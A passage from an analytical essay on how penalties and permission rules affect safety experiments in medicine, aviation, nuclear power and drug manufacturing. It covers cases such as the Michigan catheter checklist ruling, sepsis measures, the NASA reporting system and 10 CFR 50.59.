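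The inactivation rule resembles the exemption suggested earlier for the steam steriliser. A registered laboratory can try a new method of killing anthrax inside containment and faces no penalty if the method fails, because the law still treats the material as live. The penalty applies if the laboratory sends the material out before showing that the spores are dead.

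## Has fear of sanction kept medicine from finding safer practice?

An American hospital can usually adopt a practice meant to make treatment safer without asking a regulator, but it may need permission to study whether the practice works. In 2007 this requirement interrupted a study that had apparently prevented many deadly infections, and critics predicted that other hospitals would stop running similar studies. Few people have checked whether they did. Economists and doctors have better evidence on treatment rules and malpractice law, where the threat of a sanction has sometimes improved care or encouraged new devices.

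### The Michigan checklist

Doctors in intensive care often run a catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. Hospital Infection Control's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down* cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in the United States, causing up to 28,000 deaths. The CDC already recommended ways to prevent them, but busy staff did not always follow the advice.

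Peter Pronovost, an intensive care specialist at Johns Hopkins University, put five of these practices on a checklist. Staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible and remove catheters the patient no longer needed. The method had already worked at Hopkins's hospital, according to American Medical News (2008).

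Pronovost and his colleagues then introduced it across Michigan, along with a broader programme to improve safety in each unit. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reports the results from the 103 units that supplied data, covering about 376,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, according to *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a summary from the federal agency that funded the study. That is a fall of 82 per cent, although most accounts quote the study's modelled estimate of 66 per cent.

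The study had no comparison group, so infections might have fallen anyway. *Explaining Matching Michigan* describes later research that made comparisons. One analysis found that hospital deaths fell at 95 of the Michigan hospitals compared with 364 others in the region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. The programme therefore probably reduced infections.

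### Why the regulator intervened

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), must approve most federally funded American research on people before it starts. Pronovost submitted his plan to the Hopkins board in 2003, and the board classed it as exempt. The Michigan hospitals did not review it separately, and the researchers did not seek patients' consent. After the results appeared, someone complained anonymously to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces these rules for the Department of Health and Human Services.

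Hopkins argued that its own part of the project was exempt and that the hospitals were improving quality, not doing research. OHRP (2007) rejected both arguments in July. The exemption the board had used covers only the study of existing records, whereas this project collected new data and changed how staff treated patients. The grant application's cover page had described the project as non-exempt research on human subjects, and the published paper stated hypotheses and called the checklist a "study intervention". OHRP added that quality improvement can also be research and that both patients and staff were subjects.

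Specialists disagreed about the ruling. In O'Reilly (2008), *HHS shuts down Michigan patient safety study*, the health law scholar Lawrence Gostin thought OHRP might have applied the law correctly but that the case exposed profound flaws in the system. Matt Weinberg, a bioethicist in New Jersey's health department, accused the researchers of "ethical laziness". Ezekiel Emanuel, who headed bioethics at the National Institutes of Health's research hospital, said in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* that the study perfectly fitted the rules for research without consent. But a review board has to grant that exception, and the Hopkins board had not done so because it considered the whole project exempt.

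OHRP asked Hopkins for a plan to correct the breaches and imposed no fine. Hopkins still had good reason to take the letter seriously, because in 2001 OHRP had suspended most of the university's federally funded research on people. The suspension followed the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer who had inhaled the drug hexamethonium in an asthma experiment. The Hopkins board had approved that experiment, so the case supports careful review but also shows that review can fail.

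OHRP recorded that by November 2007 the Michigan hospital association had told its members to suspend all activities under the project until review boards approved it. Hopkins had also told Pronovost to stop, and had begun to check every quality improvement proposal for which it sought federal money. Hopkins told OHRP that projects of this kind collecting new data would need review and could no longer apply for an exemption.

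In its letters, OHRP described the suspension as a corrective step that Hopkins and the association took after it had found them in breach, although press reports said that OHRP had ordered it. The difference matters because institutions that fear a regulator may stop more than it asks them to, as Calfee and Craswell's theory predicts. Still, Hopkins and the association could hardly have continued collecting the data after that finding.

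### What the hospitals stopped doing

The Michigan hospitals suspended the project but kept using the checklist, although Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, wrote in the *New York Times* that the government had shut down the programme. The association's president told *Hospital Infection Control* that practices that had become normal patient care could continue, but collecting and reporting data for the project had to stop. According to Gawande, Hopkins also had to halt plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island. Patients there may have lost more than patients in Michigan, because their hospitals had not yet adopted the practices.

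The suspension lasted at least 100 days, from OHRP's letters of 6 November 2007 to its letters of 14 February 2008. OHRP (2008) then accepted that the Michigan hospitals were no longer doing research on human subjects. The checklist had become standard care, and Hopkins received only data without patients' identities. OHRP also wrote that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent, so Pronovost could probably have run it lawfully if the Hopkins board had classified it correctly.

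Although many people took the February letters as a change of position, Ivor Pritchard, OHRP's acting director, told The Hospitalist that a similar new study would still fall under the rules. He would not say whether his office would act on a complaint about one. In July 2008 Pronovost asked him about extending the programme to more states. Pritchard replied, in a letter that HHS still publishes, that hospitals could adopt the checklist without review because they already believed it worked, and that Hopkins could study their anonymous results. He considered this consistent with the original ruling. The table shows how the rules then applied to federally funded projects.

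| What the hospital does | Does a review board have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Adopts the checklist to improve care | No |
| Also counts its infections to monitor progress | No |
| Gives anonymous totals to a university that is studying how hospitals adopt the checklist | No |
| Introduces or alters the checklist to find out whether it works | Usually yes, though the board may waive consent |

The line burdens hospitals most when they test a practice before relying on it. A hospital needs no approval to adopt an unproven checklist, even though its patients face the same checklist as those at a hospital that tests it, and its staff learn less. Randomly choosing which units start first is the best way to find out whether a practice works, but it would bring the project under the rules because the researchers would be controlling the programme to answer a question.

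There is still a reasonable case for reviewing such projects. Mary Ann Baily, an ethics researcher at the Hastings Center, pointed out to Foubister that a seemingly innocuous change can do serious harm. For example, a new process could work well in a hospital with good nursing but hurt patients in one without enough nurses. Baily wanted people who knew the organisation to supervise such projects as part of ordinary clinical oversight, and saw no reason for the federal government to oversee quality improvement that was not research.

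The burden of asking permission also grows with the number of hospitals. Robert Wachter, a patient safety researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, estimated that a board takes four to six weeks to decide, and other experts told O'Reilly that approval for a large project at many sites can take a year. Some of the Michigan hospitals had no board. A project that needs permission from dozens of boards could therefore take too much time and effort to be worth starting, even if every board would have approved it.

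### Did other hospitals avoid similar studies?

Wachter expected OHRP's checklist ruling to discourage safety research. In The Hospitalist's *SHM to Challenge OHRP's Checklist Ruling*, he said Hopkins had the money to get its approvals, but he would advise his own trainees against such a study. Pronovost later said a great deal of quality improvement work had stalled and called the chill "very, very real". Both men were campaigning against the ruling, and neither named a project that someone had dropped.

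The best numbers come from a survey by Taylor, Pronovost and colleagues (2010), reported in *The Ethical Review of Health Care Quality Improvement Initiatives*. They sent it to 500 people who ran quality improvement projects and had taken part in a national safety campaign, and 126 replied. One in five respondents, about 25 people, said that the national debate about oversight had affected their current or planned projects. The effect could have been a cancelled project, a delay or just more paperwork. People with strong feelings about the debate may have been more likely to reply.

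In a second survey, 297 of 5,807 hospital chief executives responded. Of these, 23 per cent said their hospitals routinely sent quality improvement projects to a review board. Almost all said somebody in the hospital reviewed projects at least sometimes, usually managers or senior clinicians. The 5 per cent response rate is too low for firm conclusions, but the answers don't suggest that hospitals responded to the Michigan case by sending every project to a board.

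Hospitals may have protected themselves by continuing their projects but measuring less, which a count of cancelled projects would miss. Holly Taylor, who led the surveys, worried in *Survey shows QI projects do get some oversight* that staff would choose not to collect data if every project had to go to a review board. A project without data would still improve care if the practice worked, but nobody could learn from it.

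In 2010 Whicher and colleagues (2015) held discussions with 20 people who ran or oversaw quality improvement and research comparing existing treatments. Twelve gave a total of 36 examples of projects they could not clearly classify as research or practice. Six gave examples of review boards reaching inconsistent conclusions. One researcher had waited two years to get a project approved and now included a staff member in every grant application to handle regulation. Another participant had tested computer alerts that warned doctors about unsuitable drugs for elderly patients. The board made the researchers let doctors opt out, although there was some consensus on what the doctors should do.

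These examples are good evidence of confusion and delay, but the investigators chose experienced professionals as participants, and most of their stories concern projects that went ahead. The problem they describe would also remain if OHRP never punished anyone, since local boards can disagree and work slowly without fearing a sanction.

OHRP had made a similar decision before the Michigan case, ruling in 2001 that a federal project on kidney failure was research and should have gone to a review board. Another researcher, Michael Matthay, told MDedge that in 2003 OHRP halted a study sponsored by the National Institutes of Health because of its design. He said the delay held back results that had a significant effect on patient care. Here again a regulator interrupted useful research, but the researchers eventually resumed and finished it.

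Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Science Is the Thing* that review boards have become so protective that they harm science far more than they benefit participants. One of their cases is Werner Forssmann, a German doctor who in 1929 ran a catheter through a vein in his arm to his heart, although his superior had told him not to. He had planned the experiment, knew of earlier measurements in animals and had practised on a corpse. He took an X-ray to prove that the catheter had reached his heart, and later shared a Nobel Prize.

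Forssmann's case supports the premise that medicine sometimes advances when someone breaks the rules. But his story is famous because he survived and was right, and we can't tell from celebrated successes how often similar experiments failed. He also risked only himself, whereas the Michigan researchers changed other people's care. Most of the modern cases in the article are delays. In one, a professor hoped to show students a brain scan, but the approval arrived after the semester had ended.

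Morris and colleagues do identify a problem for safety research, which is that researchers who want to change an approved plan have to wait for the board to approve the change. Quality improvement usually involves adjusting a practice every few weeks as results come in, and a participant in Whicher's discussions said that boards have little training in overseeing plans that keep changing. A researcher can avoid the wait by keeping the first version of a practice, even after the data suggest a better one.

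The federal government's revised research rules, known as the Common Rule, took effect in 2019. A 2015 draft would have excluded some quality improvement projects that put accepted practices into wider use, but the final version dropped that exclusion. Under the revised rules, many low-risk studies no longer need yearly re-approval, and since 2020 a federally funded study at several American sites has generally needed approval from only one board. A new study like Michigan's would therefore probably still count as research, but its leaders could deal with one board instead of dozens.

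### Treatment rules that ran ahead of the evidence

Treatment rules can make a practice standard before anyone has tested it well. In the early 2000s Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began to measure how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of reaching hospital, and published each hospital's score.

The four-hour target was based on comparisons of patient records. Houck and colleagues (2004) found that 11.6 per cent of older patients who got antibiotics within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7 per cent of those who got them later. The difference may have had other causes, since patients with unclear symptoms wait longer for a diagnosis and may also be sicker.

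Medicare's target was for pneumonia patients to get antibiotics within four hours. Doctors often can't tell that soon whether a breathless patient has pneumonia or heart failure, so the easiest way to meet the target was to give antibiotics to both. Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with suspected pneumonia in 2003, before the target, and in 2005, after it. The share who still had that diagnosis at the end of their stay fell from 76 to 59 per cent. Medicare corrected the mistake because doctors had kept studying the rule's effects. It extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure.

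Medicare's rule on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a more complicated history. In 2001 Rivers and colleagues reported a trial of "early goal-directed therapy" at a Detroit hospital. Doctors used a catheter to monitor pressure and oxygen in a large vein and adjusted fluids, drugs and transfusions to reach fixed targets. Of the patients given this therapy, 30.5 per cent died in hospital, compared with 46.5 per cent of those given standard care. Three larger trials then compared the therapy with usual care: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mainly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England.

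| Trial | Published | Patients | Deaths with goal-directed therapy | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS | 2014 | 1,341 | 21.0% at 60 days | 18.9% at 60 days |
| ARISE | 2014 | 1,600 | 18.6% at 90 days | 18.8% at 90 days |
| ProMISe | 2015 | 1,260 | 29.5% at 90 days | 29.2% at 90 days |

(The total for ProCESS includes a third group, which received a simpler protocol.)

None of the three found a benefit. Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, took effect in October 2015, a few months after the last of them. An earlier version had required the catheter monitoring, but by October doctors could examine the patient instead. The rule-makers had therefore responded to the most important result, although they kept the monitoring as an option.

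They also kept several steps that the trials had not tested. Staff must measure lactate (a chemical in the blood that rises in severe sepsis), take blood cultures and give antibiotics within three hours. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate must receive 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. In all three trials, patients in every group generally got antibiotics and fluid early, so the trials don't show whether these steps help.

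Under SEP-1, a hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every step that applies. This resembles the flat penalty in the steriliser example. A doctor who gave less fluid to a patient with a weak heart could fail the measure as completely as one who did nothing. Medicare later accepted smaller volumes if the doctor recorded a reason.

SEP-1's fixed dose of fluid did not prevent researchers from questioning it. From 2018 to 2022, while the rule was in force, the CLOVERS trial randomly assigned 1,563 patients at 60 American hospitals to receive either more fluid, or less fluid and earlier use of drugs to raise blood pressure. All had already received one to three litres of fluid. By day 90, 14.9 per cent of the group assigned more fluid and 14.0 per cent of the other group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CLOVERS had federal funding and the backing of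 large research centres. A smaller hospital that cared about its published score might have been more reluctant to take part, unless it knew that trial patients would not count against it.

New York provides the best evidence that mandatory sepsis care saves lives. The state began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013, after doctors missed the sepsis that killed 12-year-old Rory Staunton. Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared about a million sepsis patients in New York and four other states. Deaths fell in all five states, but by the end of the study New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected without the regulations.

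Studies of SEP-1 have had mixed results. Townsend and colleagues (2022) matched similar Medicare patients and found that 21.8 per cent of those whose care met the measure died within 30 days, compared with 27.5 per cent of those whose care did not. But patients with obvious sepsis are easier to treat on time, and matching can't fully remove that difference. Rhee and colleagues (2021) compared care and deaths at 114 hospitals before and after SEP-1 began. Doctors tested lactate more often afterwards, but the death rate did not clearly change.

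New York's hospitals wrote their own protocols within the state's requirements, which makes the state's rule partly management-based. This might explain why its results look better than those of SEP-1, although New York also started with a higher death rate and had more room to improve. At first, Medicare cut hospitals' payments only if they failed to report their SEP-1 results. Under a rule it adopted in 2023, the results themselves affect payments from the 2026 fiscal year.

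### Liability can also encourage invention

Malpractice law doesn't prescribe specific steps, but it can still discourage doctors from departing from existing practice. Some American states used to judge doctors by local custom, and many later changed to a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used these changes to test whether doctors follow the standard that courts apply.

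Legal penalties apparently do affect how far doctors depart from normal practice. Frakes found that when a state adopted the national standard, its rates of caesarean section and other treatments moved towards the national average, whether they had been unusually high or unusually low, closing 30 to 50 per cent of the gap. The effect therefore depends on which practice the law treats as normal. Frakes did not study experiments, however, so his results don't show whether doctors also became less willing to test something new.

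In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo examined state laws that reduced doctors' exposure to lawsuits, for example by capping damages. Patents for medical devices fell after these reforms, mostly in the specialties where patients sue most often. This contradicts Parchomovsky and Stein's theory, which suggests that easing malpractice liability should help inventors.

The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for equipment that makes injuries less likely. A surgeon who could lose a large sum over a misplaced instrument has a reason to buy a better imaging system, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent one. If the law caps damages, the surgeon gains less from safer equipment. Liability can therefore encourage innovation when a new product reduces harm that would lead to damages, but it discourages innovation when the product itself is likely to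 lead to lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo documented the second situation in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. Many broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont, whose material in each implant had cost only a few cents. Large suppliers then stopped selling plastics for permanent implants. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices, but innovation elsewhere in the plastics industry changed little.

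DuPont and the other suppliers earned almost nothing from implants, so even a small chance of a huge lawsuit was enough to make them leave the market. Congress responded in 1998 with a safe-harbour law that protects suppliers of implant materials, who had little control over safety, from most such suits. The manufacturers, who choose the design and earn most of the profit, remained liable.

The effect on research also depends on the size of the threat. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared industries with different liability costs and found that companies spent more on research as these costs rose from low to moderate, but less when they became very high. Their data covered manufacturers in general, so the turning point may be at a different level in medicine. The pattern still fits the two results on medical devices, since doctors' liability created customers for safer products, whereas the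 Vitek lawsuits drove suppliers out of the market.

### When doctors may depart lawfully

Doctors already have wide freedom in one area, off-label prescribing. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but a doctor may usually prescribe it for others. DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel (2006), in *The Major Role of Clinicians in the Discovery of Off-Label Drug Therapies*, traced the origins of new uses for 29 drugs that the FDA had approved in 1998. They found 143 new uses within about five years. Practising clinicians had discovered 82 of them (57 per cent) without involvement from drug companies or university researchers.

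DeMonaco and colleagues' count of reported new uses for drugs is some of the strongest evidence that experts make useful discoveries when the law lets them depart from approved practice, but it did not establish that each use worked. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21 per cent of prescriptions for common drugs in American doctors' offices were off-label, and that 73 per cent of those had little or no scientific support. Many of these prescriptions resemble the laboratory's shortened steam cycles, because nobody compares the patients with others who did not get the drug.

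Off-label prescribing can harm patients. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that harmful side effects were more common with off-label prescriptions, at 19.7 per 10,000 person-months compared with 12.5 for approved uses. The excess was concentrated among off-label uses without strong evidence, while those with strong evidence had about the same rate as approved uses. Letting doctors depart from approved uses seems to produce many good ideas and many bad prescriptions, and only later studies can show which are which.

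In Britain, campaigners argued that doctors needed more legal protection to try new treatments. Maurice Saatchi, an advertising executive and member of the House of Lords, introduced the Medical Innovation Bill after his wife died of cancer in 2011. English law does not treat doctors as negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. Saatchi believed that this test kept doctors to standard treatments even when those treatments were almost certain to fail. His bill would have protected doctors who departed from accepted treatment if they made the decision responsibly, which included consulting at least one suitably qualified colleague.

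Some eminent doctors supported him, including Michael Rawlins, the former head of the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service. They could point to the rising cost of negligence claims and to doctors and patients who said that fear of lawsuits was holding back treatment. The British Medical Association and the Medical Defence Union, which defends doctors against such claims, replied that they knew of no good evidence for this. The Union's view carries weight because frightened doctors would probably ask it for advice, although a doctor who simply chose the standard treatment would have had no reason to call.

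The opponents also had a precedent from 2002, when the High Court allowed doctors to give two teenagers with variant CJD, a fatal brain disease, a drug that nobody had tried on people with the condition. No group of doctors had experience of the treatment, but the judge held that the negligence test should not obstruct medical progress. The families went to court because the patients could not consent for themselves, so the case also shows that getting permission can take time that dying patients may not have.

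Many medical researchers feared that the Medical Innovation Bill would make it harder to learn which treatments work. A doctor who could lawfully try a remedy on one patient after another would have less reason to enter them in a trial, and the bill did not at first require doctors to record the results. The House of Lords passed an amended version in January 2015, but it failed in the House of Commons. A successor bill originally contained similar legal protection for doctors, but Parliament removed it. The resulting Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016 left the law of negligence unchanged and allowed the government to set up a database of innovative treatments and their results.

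## How do aviation, nuclear power and drug manufacturing permit departures?

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and drug factories have written narrower exceptions than Britain's Medical Innovation Bill proposed for doctors. They keep their penalties but specify who may depart from a procedure, in what circumstances, and what that person must report. Some exceptions cover emergencies and honest mistakes. Others cover planned changes, and these matter most for experiments like the test of chemical vapour.

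### Breaking a rule in an emergency

American law lets a pilot with smoke in the cockpit descend at once if necessary, without waiting for clearance from air traffic control. Under 14 CFR 91.3, printed in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot decides alone and sends a written report only if the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), asks for one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from a clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance. Drone pilots have the same power, according to eCFR's *In-flight emergency*.

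American nuclear plants have a similar power under 10 CFR 50.54(x). A plant's licence includes technical specifications, such as how many emergency pumps must be in working order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the rule in *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* to make clear that plants may depart from these specifications when necessary in an emergency. A newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR grants the same power on the same conditions: the action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, and no obvious lawful action must be available that would protect people adequately.

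A pilot does not have to show that she had no lawful alternative. The nuclear rule is also stricter about who decides. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* says that a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve the departure. The plant must then notify the NRC within an hour. The stricter terms seem reasonable, because a reactor's control room has several trained people while a pilot may be flying alone.

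Others may still second-guess a decision made under either power. When the NRC voted on the proposal in 1982, Commissioner Roberts asked the agency to consider the circumstances carefully before taking enforcement action over an emergency departure, which implies that punishment remained possible.

Following the licence can cause problems even when there is no emergency. In such cases the NRC, rather than the plant, decides whether to enforce a requirement. Guidance it issued in the 1990s lets it suspend enforcement temporarily if, for example, compliance would disturb a running reactor unnecessarily or force staff to carry out a test that does not suit the plant's condition.

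The case for emergency powers rests more on reasoning than on data. A fine comes too late to help anyone in a burning aircraft, and fear of it could make a pilot hesitate. But pilots write a report only on request, so it is hard to find out how often or how well they use the power. Emergency powers also don't help with planned experiments, because those can wait.

### Protection for people who report mistakes

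In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but their warning had not reached the crew that crashed. In April 1975, the FAA began a programme to collect such warnings.

In an early version of the FAA's reporting programme, pilots who sent their reports to the FAA within five days received a waiver of disciplinary action, but they had to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon decided that the programme would work much better if NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, received the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms of the programme, usually called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

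NASA employs current and retired pilots, mechanics and retired controllers to run the system. They remove everything that could identify the people involved and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as a receipt. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

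- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, so it excludes anyone who knowingly departs from a rule. A pilot who misreads an altitude can keep flying, but one who tries a different approach procedure because she thinks it is safer gets no waiver, even if she reports it promptly. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver because of deliberate conduct.

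In another case that Shackelford describes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, ruled that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. A federal court had explained the idea in 1982 with a cup of coffee. Someone who turns suddenly and spills it has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts it on the edge of a table has made a choice, even if she never meant it to fall. A pilot can't always tell in advance how a judge will classify what she did.

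The ASRS does protect reports from people who depart from procedure on purpose. Even when a violation was deliberate, the FAA may not use a report of it, or anything derived from that report, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A pilot who has secretly tried her own procedure can therefore tell NASA how it went without giving the FAA evidence against her. In the steriliser example, such a channel would let the researcher who tests in secret warn others about a dangerous failure without raising her 0.02 chance of punishment. She would get no credit for a success, so the channel suits warnings better than discoveries. The difference between protecting a report and forgiving the conduct it describes also matters for safe harbours for people who test AI systems.

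Similarly, an airline or manufacturer that discloses its own violation to the FAA can receive a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty. It must notify the agency immediately and carry out an agreed "comprehensive fix". This policy also covers only inadvertent violations.

In 2015 the FAA extended this approach to its ordinary inspections. Inspectors now respond to most unintentional breaches with advice or further training. They reserve legal action mainly for people who break rules intentionally or recklessly, or who refuse to correct the problem.

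Safety specialists call the principle behind these policies "just culture". European Union law defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for acts and decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. This gives people a reason to report slips that would otherwise stay hidden. But an unauthorised experiment is a wilful violation, so this definition does not protect the experimenter.

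The ASRS has received well over a million reports, and the promise of leniency probably encourages them. In AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, a lawyer for the pilots' association describes praising the system "to anyone who will listen" because of the waiver. The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality. The effect on accidents is much less certain, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to write them as well as on how many mistakes they make, and many other things have made flying safer since 1975. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the 2015 policy improved safety.

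### Experimental aircraft and the price of certification

Aviation has a separate permission for planned tests. Most aircraft need a certificate showing that they match a design the FAA has approved. Under 14 CFR 21.191, the FAA can instead issue an experimental certificate for purposes that include research and development, which covers testing new equipment and operating techniques. Applicants state the purpose of the experiment, how many flights it will take and where they will fly. The FAA then sets limits. For example, experimental aircraft generally may not carry paying passengers and must avoid densely populated areas unless the FAA allows otherwise. These limits reduce the harm a failed test can do to other people (H in the steriliser example), while the pilot knowingly accepts much of the remaining risk.

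People who build their own aircraft also fly on experimental certificates. The National Transportation Safety Board found that in 2011 amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10 per cent of the American general aviation fleet, which excludes airliners, but had about 21 per cent of its fatal accidents. The looser rules for these aircraft may be one reason, and another may be that amateur builders often make an aircraft's first flight themselves.

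The cost of certification kept many angle-of-attack indicators out of older factory-built aircraft. These instruments warn the pilot before the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and stalls, or stops producing enough lift. The warning is useful because loss of control is a leading cause of fatal accidents in small aircraft. An amateur builder could just install an indicator, but the owner of a factory-built Cessna needed a certified device and an approved installation. The rule protected pilots from unreliable equipment, but the usual alternative was to fly without an indicator.

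The FAA simplified approval for these indicators in 2014. Two years later it adopted a broader policy on "non-required safety enhancing equipment". The policy makes approval easier for devices that the rules don't require, provided they are likely to improve safety and would do little harm if they failed. The test is sensible for a regulator with limited information, which can judge the harm from a failure more easily than the benefit of a new device.

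A rewrite of Part 23, the FAA's design rules for small aeroplanes, took effect in August 2017 and replaced many detailed prescriptions with performance-based rules. Manufacturers can show compliance by following industry standards that the FAA has accepted, and the committees that write these standards can revise them faster than the FAA can amend a regulation. The effect on accidents is hard to measure because the rewrite mainly affects new designs, and most small aircraft in use are decades old.

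### How a nuclear plant screens its own experiments

American nuclear plants can, in many cases, make changes and run tests without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Every plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and contains calculations of what would happen in various accidents. Under 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), a plant may change what the report describes, or run a test that the report does not mention, unless the plan would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. In those cases, it needs a licence amendment.

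*Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) shows how staff apply the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sent this final draft to the NRC for endorsement. In one example, a plant wants to move its operators from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. Operators inspect the plant in the middle of each shift, so the gap between inspections would grow from four hours to six.

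The staff first check whether the change affects the technical specifications or falls under a more specific regulation. If it does neither, they screen it by asking whether it affects a safety function described in the report. Procedures for staffing shifts usually don't. But this plant's report assumes that a burst high-pressure pipe could go unnoticed for up to four hours, until operators found it on their rounds. Six-hour gaps between rounds would make that assumption false, so the change needs a full written evaluation.

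The guidelines leave the example there. The table suggests how an evaluation might continue, with some of the eight criteria combined.

| Would the change… | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| make an accident more than minimally more frequent? | No. Less frequent inspections would not make this pipe burst more often. |
| make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to fail? | Perhaps. Steam could reach nearby pumps for two hours longer. |
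| cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose from an accident or equipment failure? | Engineers would have to calculate it. |
| create a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a different result? | Perhaps, if six hours of leakage would flood equipment that four hours would not. |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactivity? | Probably not. |
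| depart from the report's method of calculation? | No, if the engineers only replace four hours with six. |

If the answer to any question is yes, the plant must apply for an amendment. Otherwise it can go ahead. It keeps the written evaluation, and at least every 24 months it sends the NRC a summary of such changes and tests.

The same process applies to experiments. A plant with a boiling-water reactor needs a full evaluation the first time it adds zinc to the cooling water to reduce radioactivity, or hydrogen to prevent cracks in the metal. Both treatments later became common, so the requirement did not stop plants from trying them. A test on equipment that staff have properly isolated from the rest of the plant needs no full evaluation. This resembles the proposed exemption for deliberately contaminated test pieces that are always steamed before leaving the laboratory.

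The rule could hold back safer methods because the staff judge each criterion separately. The guidelines do not let them offset a more frequent accident with milder consequences, so a change that made the plant much safer overall could still need an amendment if it was slightly worse in one respect. The rule is good at finding changes that might do harm, but it does not require the staff to consider whether a change is worth making.

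### What counts as a minimal increase

Before 1999 a nuclear plant needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC (1999) staff proposed to drop this term and permit minimal increases in risk. The trade association says that under the old rule plants asked for approval of many changes that hardly affected safety, and withdrew some beneficial changes because of the burden of obtaining an amendment. This is direct testimony that requiring permission stopped improvements, but it comes from the regulated industry and includes no count. The association also reports that the industry and the NRC disagreed about what the rule required. Plants spent substantial resources on long evaluations of insignificant changes, much as Calfee and Craswell's theory predicts for organisations that are unsure what a rule requires.

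The draft guidelines treat an increase in an accident's frequency as minimal if the increase is no more than 10 per cent, or if the accident remains rarer than about one in a million. For radiation doses, the NRC staff proposed allowing an increase of up to 10 per cent of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. A hypothetical plant with a calculated dose of 5 and a limit of 25 could raise the dose by 2.

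The next change would start from 7, because the report must include earlier changes. The gap would then be 18, and the plant could add another 1.8. After seven such steps, it would have used more than half of its original margin, although every step was minimal. A separate guideline value for each accident can stop the process sooner. An NRC advisory committee reviewing the proposal still thought that the 10 per cent figure was not sufficiently justified, and wanted a clearer explanation of how to manage incremental changes.

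The plant also decides for itself whether an amendment is necessary, and it saves time and money by concluding that one is not. Inspectors can check the written evaluations, and researchers could use the two-yearly summaries to count the tests plants run. Without that count, and without figures on how many approved changes went wrong, the evidence shows only that the rule allows experiments, not how safely plants use it.

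### When approval freezes a drug factory

A drug company describes its manufacturing process when it applies for approval. FDA's *Innovation and Continuous Improvement in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2004) explains that the operating conditions in this description become binding commitments, even though the description may rest on limited data. The company must notify the regulator of most later changes, and many need approval in advance. The report describes the resulting attitude as "the product is approved and validated - do not change".

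FDA's *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century* (2004), the final report of a two-year initiative, acknowledges that companies had often been reluctant to change their processes because of "perceived, and sometimes real, regulatory hurdles". This is stronger evidence than a complaint from industry, because FDA had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own fault. But the staff report attributes the industry's inefficiency mainly to "self-imposed" constraints, and mentions suggestions that companies had little economic reason to improve their factories. It doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

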